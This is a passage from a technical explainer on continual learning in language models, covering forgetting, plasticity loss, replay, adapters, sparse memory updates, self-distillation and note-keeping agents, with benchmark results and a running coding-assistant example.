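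Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The model still had the facts but had lost "task alignment", roughly the ability to apply them to the question asked. Safety training can show the same pattern. In another of their experiments, ten examples were enough to restore refusals that fine-tuning had removed.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how facts can become hidden and then reappear. The study found that recall of old facts could collapse when training on new ones began, recover as that training continued, and then decline slowly. The recovery was surprising because the new training data never included the old facts.

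They reproduced this in a small network that links a key, representing the subject of a fact, to an answer. Each key is a mixture:

key = √α · (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) · (part specific to this fact)

Early in training, the new facts all require a similar correction. Because every key contains the shared part, that correction also moves the internal representations of the old facts, all in the same direction and at a speed proportional to α. This shifts the model's predictions towards the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, so the model makes more errors on old facts whose answers lie elsewhere. The positions of those old facts relative to one another hardly change. Even when accuracy was lowest, the model still ranked the right answer first within its own part of the vocabulary for most of them.

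The recovery depends on normalisation, which holds the network's internal signals to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little of the signal to distinguish one fact from another. This doesn't hurt performance on the new facts while the network is still getting them wrong. Once the network has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training removes it and the old facts become readable again. The same small network without normalisation never recovered the old facts.

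The slow decline afterwards has a different cause. Learning each new fact also causes small changes specific to the old facts most like it. These changes accumulate, and undoing the shared shift doesn't reverse them. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, only this gradual loss occurred.

Palit and colleagues worked mainly with synthetic facts and small models, but they also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. This result makes it more likely that some of the knowledge real systems seem to forget is still there but hidden, though it doesn't show how much.

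The distinction matters for automatic rollback. If a release test score falls from 100% to 10%, the system can't tell from the score alone whether the knowledge is hidden or erased. Restoring an earlier checkpoint might discard a week of useful learning when brief retraining would have fixed the problem. But if the knowledge were gradually eroding, waiting for it to recover would be the wrong choice. A system could run Zheng and colleagues' test on a copy of itself, but only if it had kept enough old questions to retrain on some and test on others.

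### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn new things. This is a problem even when forgetting is acceptable. The two-weight model can't show it because the model's gradient on task B depends only on how far w1 is from 3. From a given distance, the model learns B equally fast no matter how long it has been training. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity even when they are deep. The loss arises with the nonlinear units that make neural networks powerful.

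Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with photographs from 1,000 categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, so there were about half a million possible tasks. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others before moving to the next pair. Its weights started at random values and carried over from task to task, except those in the output layer, which were reset each time. Since the tasks didn't get harder and the old ones never came up again, a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

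Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network or worse, and performance declined substantially at every learning rate the researchers tried.

The loss can occur even when conditions stay constant. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with fixed friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have also used to train language models from human feedback.

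Networks lose the ability to learn partly because some units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs max(0, w·x), which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel and never negative. If a large update moves w from 0.2 to −0.3, the unit outputs zero for every image. Its gradient is then also zero, so w stays at −0.3 however long training continues. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 scrambled-digit tasks, up to a quarter of the units stopped responding in this way at one learning rate.

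The average size of the weights also grew, and more of the units became redundant. However, these changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches units off during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, recycles units that contribute little. It gives every unit a usefulness score, a running average of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At long intervals, it resets the lowest-scoring unit, giving it random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. A grace period protects the new unit from immediate replacement. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning well through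 5,000 photograph tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also worked there, though less well.

This shows that loss of plasticity isn't inevitable in neural networks, but it is weaker evidence that a network would keep learning in an unattended run. Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, which is the lifetime tuning that Mesbahi and colleagues criticise. In the robot experiments, continual backpropagation was very sensitive to its settings unless the researchers also added a weight penalty. The photograph tasks measured only new learning, not how much the networks retained.

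### Do language models lose plasticity?

Small language models lose a modest amount of their ability to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

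At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because experience with other languages helped. Eventually, every model got worse. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve to the starting points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore increases the number of tokens before the decline by about 77%. If the curve holds for a model with 7 billion weights, more than twenty times larger than any tested, the decline would begin after about 9 trillion tokens.

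An assistant of that size training on 10 million tokens of corrections a day would need about 2,500 years to get through 9 trillion. But pre-training counts towards that total too. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pre-training, those models also lost plasticity. A model could therefore have gone through much of the 9 trillion before release. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a 2025 paper, supports this concern by linking longer pre-training on general web text to worse results after fine-tuning. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the effect appeared in models with a billion weights after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent sign of it at 2 trillion.

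The curve also doesn't cover every way a deployed system could learn. The experiments used next-token prediction on ordinary text and changed all the weights. Reinforcement learning and training a small adapter may each degrade a network at a different rate.

The causes are also less clear than in the image networks. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, the number of inactive units didn't increase after the fifth cycle, though the model's learning kept getting worse. An operator therefore couldn't rely on counting inactive units to tell when a model needed intervention.

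Resetting a network to random weights restores its plasticity but erases what it has learned. *FIRE* (2026), which tests a gentler, partial reset, found that fully reset language models did worse in further pre-training than models that kept their old weights and had already lost some plasticity. The regained plasticity didn't make up for the lost learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest recycling inactive units and limiting weight growth more strongly, but they tested neither on their own models.

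## How well can current methods add to a model's weights without losing what was there?

Current methods can teach a small or mid-sized language model a new skill or a thousand new facts while keeping most of its other test scores close to where they were. So far they have done this only over short sequences, and people had to supply something that a deployed system may not have, such as old data, a reliable reward or the boundaries between tasks.

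### Replaying old material

Replay, the long-standing remedy of mixing old examples into new training, sometimes needs only a little old material. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text, raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in a small amount of the original text. The models got almost no worse at predicting the original text.

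Replay works less well when the tasks differ sharply. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) trained T5-Large, a language model with about 770 million weights, on a series of text tasks such as sorting news articles and judging reviews. After the last task, the model was tested on all of them.

| Training method | Average accuracy after 5 tasks (%) | After 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
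| Ordinary training of all weights | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter, trained on every task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| A new adapter for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| New adapters at right angles to earlier ones (O-LoRA) | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 75.9 | 71.3 |
| All tasks at once, for comparison | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Replay prevented most of the collapse, but the model still scored 22 points below one trained on all 15 tasks together. A larger store of old examples would presumably narrow the gap, but replaying it would take more compute. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that today's models also go through several stages of training, which makes it harder to decide what to replay. Sometimes the operator can't keep the old data at all. Red Hat, the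 software company where most of Nayak's team worked, mentions privacy law and licensing agreements as obstacles in a 2025 post about the team's method. A coding assistant would face both, since its old examples are its customers' code.

### Keeping new changes out of the way

An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, but this rules out forgetting only while the adapter is switched off. When it is on, every answer depends on it, and a single adapter can forget one task while learning the next. After 15 tasks, the model with one adapter scored even lower than the model whose weights had all changed.

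Giving each task a new adapter works much better. O-LoRA also pushes each new adapter to change the weights in directions at right angles to the earlier changes. But somebody has to tell the system when each new task begins, and the number of adapters grows with the number of tasks.

The two-weight model shows why updating at right angles helps. Task A depends on w1 + w2, so its output changes only when the weights move along the direction (1, 1). When the weights are at (1, 1), task B's gradient pulls them in the direction (2, 0). Subtracting the part of that pull along the direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1). Moving that way takes the weights to (3, −1), which solves both tasks without training on A's example again.

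Nayak and colleagues apply this idea to all of a model's weights, without adapters. The difficulty is finding the directions that matter. To do this, they use singular value decomposition, which breaks a grid of weights into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Their method protects the strongest patterns by removing the part of each gradient that would disturb them.

Strength is only a proxy for importance, though. When the two-weight model's weights are (1, 1), the strongest direction happens to be (1, 1), which is the right one to protect. But the weights (2, 0) solve task A equally well, and their strongest direction is (1, 0). Protecting that direction would remove all of B's gradient, so the model could never learn B.

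### Did Red Hat solve continual learning?

The experiments support a much narrower claim than the title of Red Hat's post, "How we solved continual learning in LLMs". The method beat earlier ones on the 15 tasks and came within about five points of joint training, which means training on all the tasks at once. Nayak and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on a more varied series that included arithmetic, coding and several languages. It averaged 48.4%, against 52.3% for joint training, and its backward transfer was positive, at 7.1 points.

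They then tested abilities that the model had before the series began:

| Ability | Original model | After the series |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| General reasoning | 40.2 | 34.2 |
| Questions in several languages | 23.5 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 70.5 | 76.6 |
| Physical common sense | 76.2 | 77.6 |

The model lost 70% of its arithmetic score. Red Hat called this and the fall in reasoning a "modest drop". The average of the six scores did fall only slightly, from 47.2 to 46.6, so the model would probably have passed a release test that checked only the average. Safety held up better. The new model's answers were safer than the original's in 18% of comparisons, equally safe in 78% and less safe in 4%.

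The method also depends on people to mark where each task starts, because it repeats its decomposition at that point. It needs samples from the previous task to decide how much of each layer to protect, and Nayak and colleagues report that performance falls sharply if it protects the wrong number of directions. Red Hat's post lists this sensitivity as a limitation, along with the concern that a capacity budget fixed in advance may not suit a long stream of tasks, such as an assistant would face over a year of learning.

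### Writing to a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduced interference by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a pool of one million slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. Training can then store a fact in a few slots while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general work. The method therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It borrows a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

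score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of background batches of general web text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads in a batch. If 999 background batches read the first slot and only 9 read the second, the slots' logarithms are about 0.001 and 4.6. The second slot scores about 4,600 times higher, so the method trains it and leaves the first unchanged.

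Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which trained only the 500 top-scoring slots for each batch. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

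This method is attractive for unattended learning because it doesn't require marked boundaries between tasks. Its weakness over long runs is that the background counts come from general text and stay fixed during training, so they protect what the model knew before release but not what it has learned since. A slot that now stores `audit_write` still looks unused in the old counts, so a later fact could overwrite it. Refreshing the counts might fix this, but someone would have to choose text that represents everything worth keeping. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the model forgot considerably more when the background counts came from the trivia questions themselves instead of general text.

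The original method also needs a model that already has a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models. In its experiments, the sparse updates caused little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged performance on school-level mathematics problems. Both papers concentrate on facts, which a search tool can often supply without training. Lin and colleagues hope to use sparse updates to help an agent get better at coding from experience, but they leave that to future work.

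### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns only from answers that its current version has written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that learning from its own answers makes a model forget much less than supervised fine-tuning does.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-weight model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Because a model can forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Scores on older skills barely changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell as the model improved on the new task, most steeply when that task was mathematics.

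Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, then for a given request

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the trained model makes the starting model's usual answers much less likely.

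Suppose programmers ask the coding assistant for a function that reads dates. The starting model writes a faulty version 60% of the time, a correct version with a loop 30% of the time and a correct version with a library 10% of the time. Both methods below bring the success rate to 96%:

| Answer | Starting model | Trained on its own successes | Trained to copy library examples |
|---|---|---|---|
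| Faulty | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Correct, with a loop | 30% | 72% | 1% |
| Correct, with a library | 10% | 24% | 95% |
| KL from starting model | 0 | 1.27 | 2.42 |

Reinforcement learning keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct versions because it only has to remove the faulty version. Training on the copied examples also makes the model stop using the loop, which the task did not require.

To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise both digits and clothes, then trained it further on digits alone. In the further training, any odd answer was correct for an odd digit and any even answer for an even one, so many solutions were equally good. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 71% for the language models. The total change in the weights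 accounted for only 34% in the small network. Weighting each change by its importance, the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, raised that to 58%.

A further experiment makes it more plausible that models forget because they are trained on examples far from the answers they would already give. The researchers worked out which correct labels would move the small network least and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting.

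An automatic system could use this result, because it can measure KL divergence on the new task without old data. But the approach needs a reward that distinguishes success from failure, and a model that occasionally succeeds so there is something to reward. Both requirements are awkward in deployment. If the assistant has never encountered `audit_write`, it will almost never write it by chance. The experiments also covered only one new task at a time. A model that changes slightly for each of a hundred tasks could still end up far from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

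In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tracked this kind of drift over a short sequence of tasks. They used three models of about a billion weights each, small enough to run on a laptop, and trained each model on three tasks in turn: central bank statements, school science and arithmetic. Each task had 500 training examples, and each model kept the same LoRA adapter from task to task, without replay. After each task, they measured how far the model's predictions had moved on a fixed set of unrelated prompts.

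This check sometimes revealed harmful changes that did not show up in task scores. Arithmetic consistently caused the largest increase in drift. The three models had identical training settings, yet Google's Gemma drifted more than Qwen or Llama. An alarm threshold that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another, and somebody would have to set it again whenever the company changed models.

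### Learning from a demonstration

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) deals with answers that a model would never produce by itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a model can often follow an example in its context window before it has been trained on that example.

The method runs the same model in two roles, student and teacher. The student sees only a request, such as "record this login", while the teacher also sees a demonstration that uses `audit_write`. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those the teacher would give at that point. After enough examples, the model can use `audit_write` without seeing a demonstration.

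The training is on-policy because the student writes the answers, and the teacher stays close to the original model because it is nearly the same model. On a tool-use test, showing a 7-billion-parameter model the right demonstration raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. With the demonstration, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the demonstrations.

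Shenfeld and colleagues taught that model three skills separately. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six tests of older abilities.

| New skill | Score before training | Score after copying | Score after SDFT | Older abilities after copying | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
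| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

A single model trained on all three skills in turn with SDFT kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill soon after training moved on to the next.

These are the best retention results of any method here that stores no old data, but some forgetting remains. After the science training, the score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a decline that would be noticeable in an assistant that has to obey a team's formatting rules. The average for older abilities fell by only one point because gains in coding and common-sense reasoning offset part of the loss.

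SDFT also needs good demonstrations. For the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues collected up to eight answers per question from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and kept one that matched the known solution. In another experiment, they taught the model about natural disasters from 2025. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly when the teacher's prompt included both an article and a worked answer, but 75% when the prompt included only the article. A deployed assistant would mostly have noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations, which they leave to future work.

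Researchers noticed and fixed two problems with the method. Training became unstable when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, so they gave it a running average of those weights instead. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even when they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training stopped this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call the fix a heuristic. In an unattended run, a habit like that could persist until a test happened to cover it.

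### What somebody still has to supply

The methods differ most in what they ask of the people around them:

| Method | Record of the past | Guidance on new material | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples, stored or generated | Ordinary training examples | Which examples to keep and how many to mix in |
| A new adapter for each task | Earlier adapters | Ordinary training examples | Where each task begins |
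| Protecting strong directions | Samples from the previous task | Ordinary training examples | Where each task begins and how much to protect |
| Sparse memory | Slot counts from background text | Facts, with several paraphrases of each | What the background text should contain and how many slots to train |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | None | A reward that recognises success | How far to let the model move |
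| SDFT | None | Good demonstrations | How quickly the teacher should follow the student |

Developers could make some of these choices before an unattended run begins. The guidance is harder to arrange in advance because it has to continue, and stay accurate, for as long as the model learns.

All of the methods also need a way to decide when to stop training. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths for SDFT and reported results from the checkpoint that scored best on held-out questions about the new task. A deployed system could do the same only if it had a supply of new questions with trusted answers.

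### Eight methods and four kinds of change

The experiments so far mostly test whether a model can add something new and keep the rest, not whether it can also revise outdated facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on several kinds of change. Nearly all of its tests use Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

GEPA and ACE leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions. GEPA revises a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE edits a running list of advice. Supervised fine-tuning and SDFT learn from supplied answers. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.), compares several of the model's own answers to the same question, while SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Cartridges trains a compact block of stored context for a frozen model. In-place TTT adjusts some weights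 while the model reads an input and resets them afterwards.

| Kind of change | Test | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished with all three skills at or above their starting levels | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Revised facts | Facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the starting level and largely preserved unchanged facts | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
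| Slow, noisy drift | Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict whether the share price would rise | SDFT reached about 62% on later years | GRPO got worse on both past and future years |
| Effects of the model's own actions | Chains of up to ten linked tasks in an email program | Supervised fine-tuning and ACE both beat untrained models | The other six methods took no part |

A plausible explanation for SDFT's mixed record is that the researchers modified it to use the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. This pulls the student towards its earlier answers, which helps when those answers are still good and hurts when they are out of date.

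It's less clear why SDFT lowered accuracy on facts that had not changed, and the drop may be partly an artefact of the test. The test had only 50 unchanged facts, so the fall from 0.30 to 0.15 amounts to seven or eight of them. Many of the Wikipedia edits also changed only the format. The researchers made a cleaner version by allowing only certain kinds of fact, having a language model discard cosmetic edits and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers. In that version, SDFT no longer lowered accuracy on the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the revised ones either. GRPO and SDPO learned some of the revised facts, scoring about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

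Both versions therefore suggest that SDFT, at least as modified here, is poor at replacing old facts. The evidence that it corrupts other facts is much weaker. The cleaning also matters because it is a form of data selection. A deployed system would receive the uncleaned edits, and its developers would have to build a filter that kept working as the problems in them changed.

GRPO failed on the company reports because its reward was nearly random. A share price can fall after an encouraging report, and GRPO then rewards the model for misreading it. SDFT's 62% may be partly due to chance. Each year had 50 test reports, so if the final figure comes from a single remaining year, it means 31 correct predictions. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 6% of the time.

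The email test is the closest to real use, since each task depended on what the model had done in the previous one. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model never completed a chain of more than one task. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-task chains but only 6.7% of ten-task chains. ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-task chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Both kinds of learning can therefore help an agent, but the fine-tuning relied on a stronger model, which a leading model wouldn't have.

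None of the methods suited every kind of change, so somebody has to know which kind is happening. Suppose the coding assistant receives three corrections. One programmer replaces `log_event` with `audit_write` because the old function no longer exists. Another rejects a good suggestion in a hurry. A third rewrites a query for a database that the team has just adopted. All three appear in the data as a suggestion followed by a replacement, but the right response to the first is to overwrite an old fact, to the second to learn nothing, and to the third to add a skill without disturbing existing ones.

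These results suggest that GRPO would be a reasonable choice for the first correction but could learn the wrong lesson from the second. SDFT would be safer with the third but might resist the first. An engineer who knew about the migration could choose between them, but an unattended system would have to infer the kind of change from the corrections themselves, and none of the eight methods has a component for doing that.

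Even with the algorithm fixed, the researchers similarly adjusted the learning rate to the kind of change they knew was coming. For GRPO, they used 0.00001 on new subjects but 0.000003 on revised facts and company reports, where the higher rate had made models give the most common answer every time. They also computed GRPO's reward from the true answers, which a deployed assistant often wouldn't have.

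All of these results come from small models. The comparison used one 8-billion-weight model for almost everything, with its extended reasoning switched off, and the methods could rank differently on a larger model. Evidence about the effect of size is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' science test, SDFT scored below ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion.

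The sequences were also short. The main weight-changing methods trained on 500 examples per stage, or about 16 gradient steps, and the longest sequence had six stages, for a total of fewer than 100 steps. An assistant that took one step an hour would take that many steps in four days.

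## Could a frozen model with written notes do the same job?

A deployed assistant can also learn with its weights frozen if it writes down what it finds out and rereads it later. For facts about a particular workplace, this currently seems to work better than changing the weights, though notes need upkeep. It's much less clear that notes can replace weight changes when an assistant has to learn a new skill.

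The program around a model, which engineers call its harness, controls what goes into the context window before each answer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, describes the usual ways of doing this. A harness can load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, or search a larger store for material that fits the current request. It can also open a skill, a folder of instructions and resources for one type of job, when that job comes up.

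The main advantage of notes is that people can read them and change one, such as the line about `audit_write`, without disturbing the rest. Notes also take effect immediately, after a single correction. Ten thousand teams can keep separate notes while sharing one set of weights, so the company can still process many customers' requests together efficiently. The *Overhang* essay points out that giving each user separate weights would lose that efficiency.

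Notes have to fit in the context window, though. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a typical task takes up half of it, and the assistant writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. After that, the assistant has to compress or search them, and a search may miss what matters. For example, a payment report might fail on the last day of every month because five services round dates differently. The assistant may have a note about each service but none that mentions payments, so a search for "payment report" would turn up nothing useful.

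*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a set of tests for this kind of absorption. The tests measure whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knew, bring up a fact that a request only hints at, and drop outdated beliefs.

### Does learning need new weights?

Dwarkesh Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if it can only carry lessons from one session to the next by writing text files. He imagines teaching the saxophone this way. A student who has never played tries the instrument, fails and writes down what went wrong. Each new student reads the notes before trying, but is still a beginner however good the notes become.

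Steven Byrnes makes a more general argument about models trained to imitate people in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In a reply to a comment on the essay, Byrnes compares learning from context to choosing among hypotheses the model can already represent. If the right hypothesis lies far outside that set, a longer context doesn't help. Similarly, a program that can fit only straight lines will still return a straight line when given a million points from a curve. Byrnes calls the point narrow and warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence.

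The *Overhang* essay describes an experiment that fits this side of the argument. Models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, one after the other from text in their context. With ordinary learning from context, a model lost the first language when it was given the second. The researchers then added blocks whose weights update at several speeds as the model reads. With three levels of these blocks, the model did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. This shows that weight changes can relieve a real limit of the context window, although the experiment covered a much shorter period than a year of work.

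The same essay also gives the opposing case, that large context windows, good search and more capable models might make up for frozen weights, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A reply to Patel in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that nobody yet gives language models the context of a person's recent work, and that memory features and links to other software will soon supply it. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that takes the same view, predicts that notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 because newer models handle them better.

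The two sides partly have different jobs in mind. An assistant in an accounts department mostly needs to know how that firm does things, and somebody could write nearly all of that down, but an assistant meant to found a new branch of mathematics needs ideas that aren't in anyone's notes. The saxophone comparison also leaves out programs, a kind of note that students can't use. An assistant can store a program and run it later, even if it couldn't reliably carry out the steps unaided.

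### What agents with frozen weights have learned

Asawa and colleagues tested how much current agents improve with experience in six fields: software engineering, database queries, disease outbreaks, sales forecasting, radio monitoring and poker. In the radio task, an agent reads 90 scans in turn and reports which parts of a frequency band are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long stretches, so the agent has to remember the ones it can't currently detect.

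None of the systems changed any weights. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each one achieved over a copy of itself that started every problem from scratch.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier problems | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding harness that shortens old material | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
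| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves ten | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record of earlier problems | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, a running list of advice | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 9 points, so the systems near the top are hard to rank. Still, no method of choosing what to remember was clearly better than keeping everything, plausibly because an agent has to write its notes before it knows which details the next problem will require.

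The best system improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all at poker, the software tasks or the disease studies. The sequences were also only tens of problems long. An agent can't fit a full record of a year's work in its context window, so the strongest method here is the least suited to a long deployment.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. All 17 systems tested had frozen weights and could carry notes from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels when it could revise each failed submission once after feedback, and finished all five levels in 28 tasks.

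These scores don't show how much the agents learned, because there was no comparison with agents whose notes were wiped before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that this comparison is still needed. The median system passed level one in 62.5% of tasks and completed all five levels in 8.3%. A system that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete all five in 9.5% of tasks, so the drop isn't evidence that the agents learned or that they failed to learn.

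### Notes compared with weight changes

Comparing notes with weight updates requires testing both on the same tasks. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. They built four streams of related tasks: 22 bug reports from one code repository, 21 file-handling jobs in a simulated set of apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each new task before learning from them.

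The "notes" were transcripts of the agent's own earlier attempts. In the best-performing version, the agent kept one successful transcript per task until it reached its limit of about 76,000 tokens. The weight changes came from training a LoRA adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| System | Weights changed? | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
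| No learning | No | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| GRPO only | Yes | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts only | No | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | Yes | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Transcripts produced a gain of more than 20 points, compared with about 8 for GRPO. Adding GRPO to the best transcript method gained only another 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two averages. The benefit of GRPO was clearer when the agent also kept transcripts of failures: it raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of stream and task order.

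The agents' behaviour suggests why the combination can help. With transcripts, the agent stopped looking up things it had already seen, which saved time. But it also began to skip checks that each new task needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, and the agent still avoided repeated lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

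Changing the weights didn't always help. SDPO trains the model to match a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback. Used alone, it left the average slightly below the untrained agent's. GRPO learned from 32 graded attempts per task, but a programmer who asks for a bug fix won't normally grade 32 versions of it.

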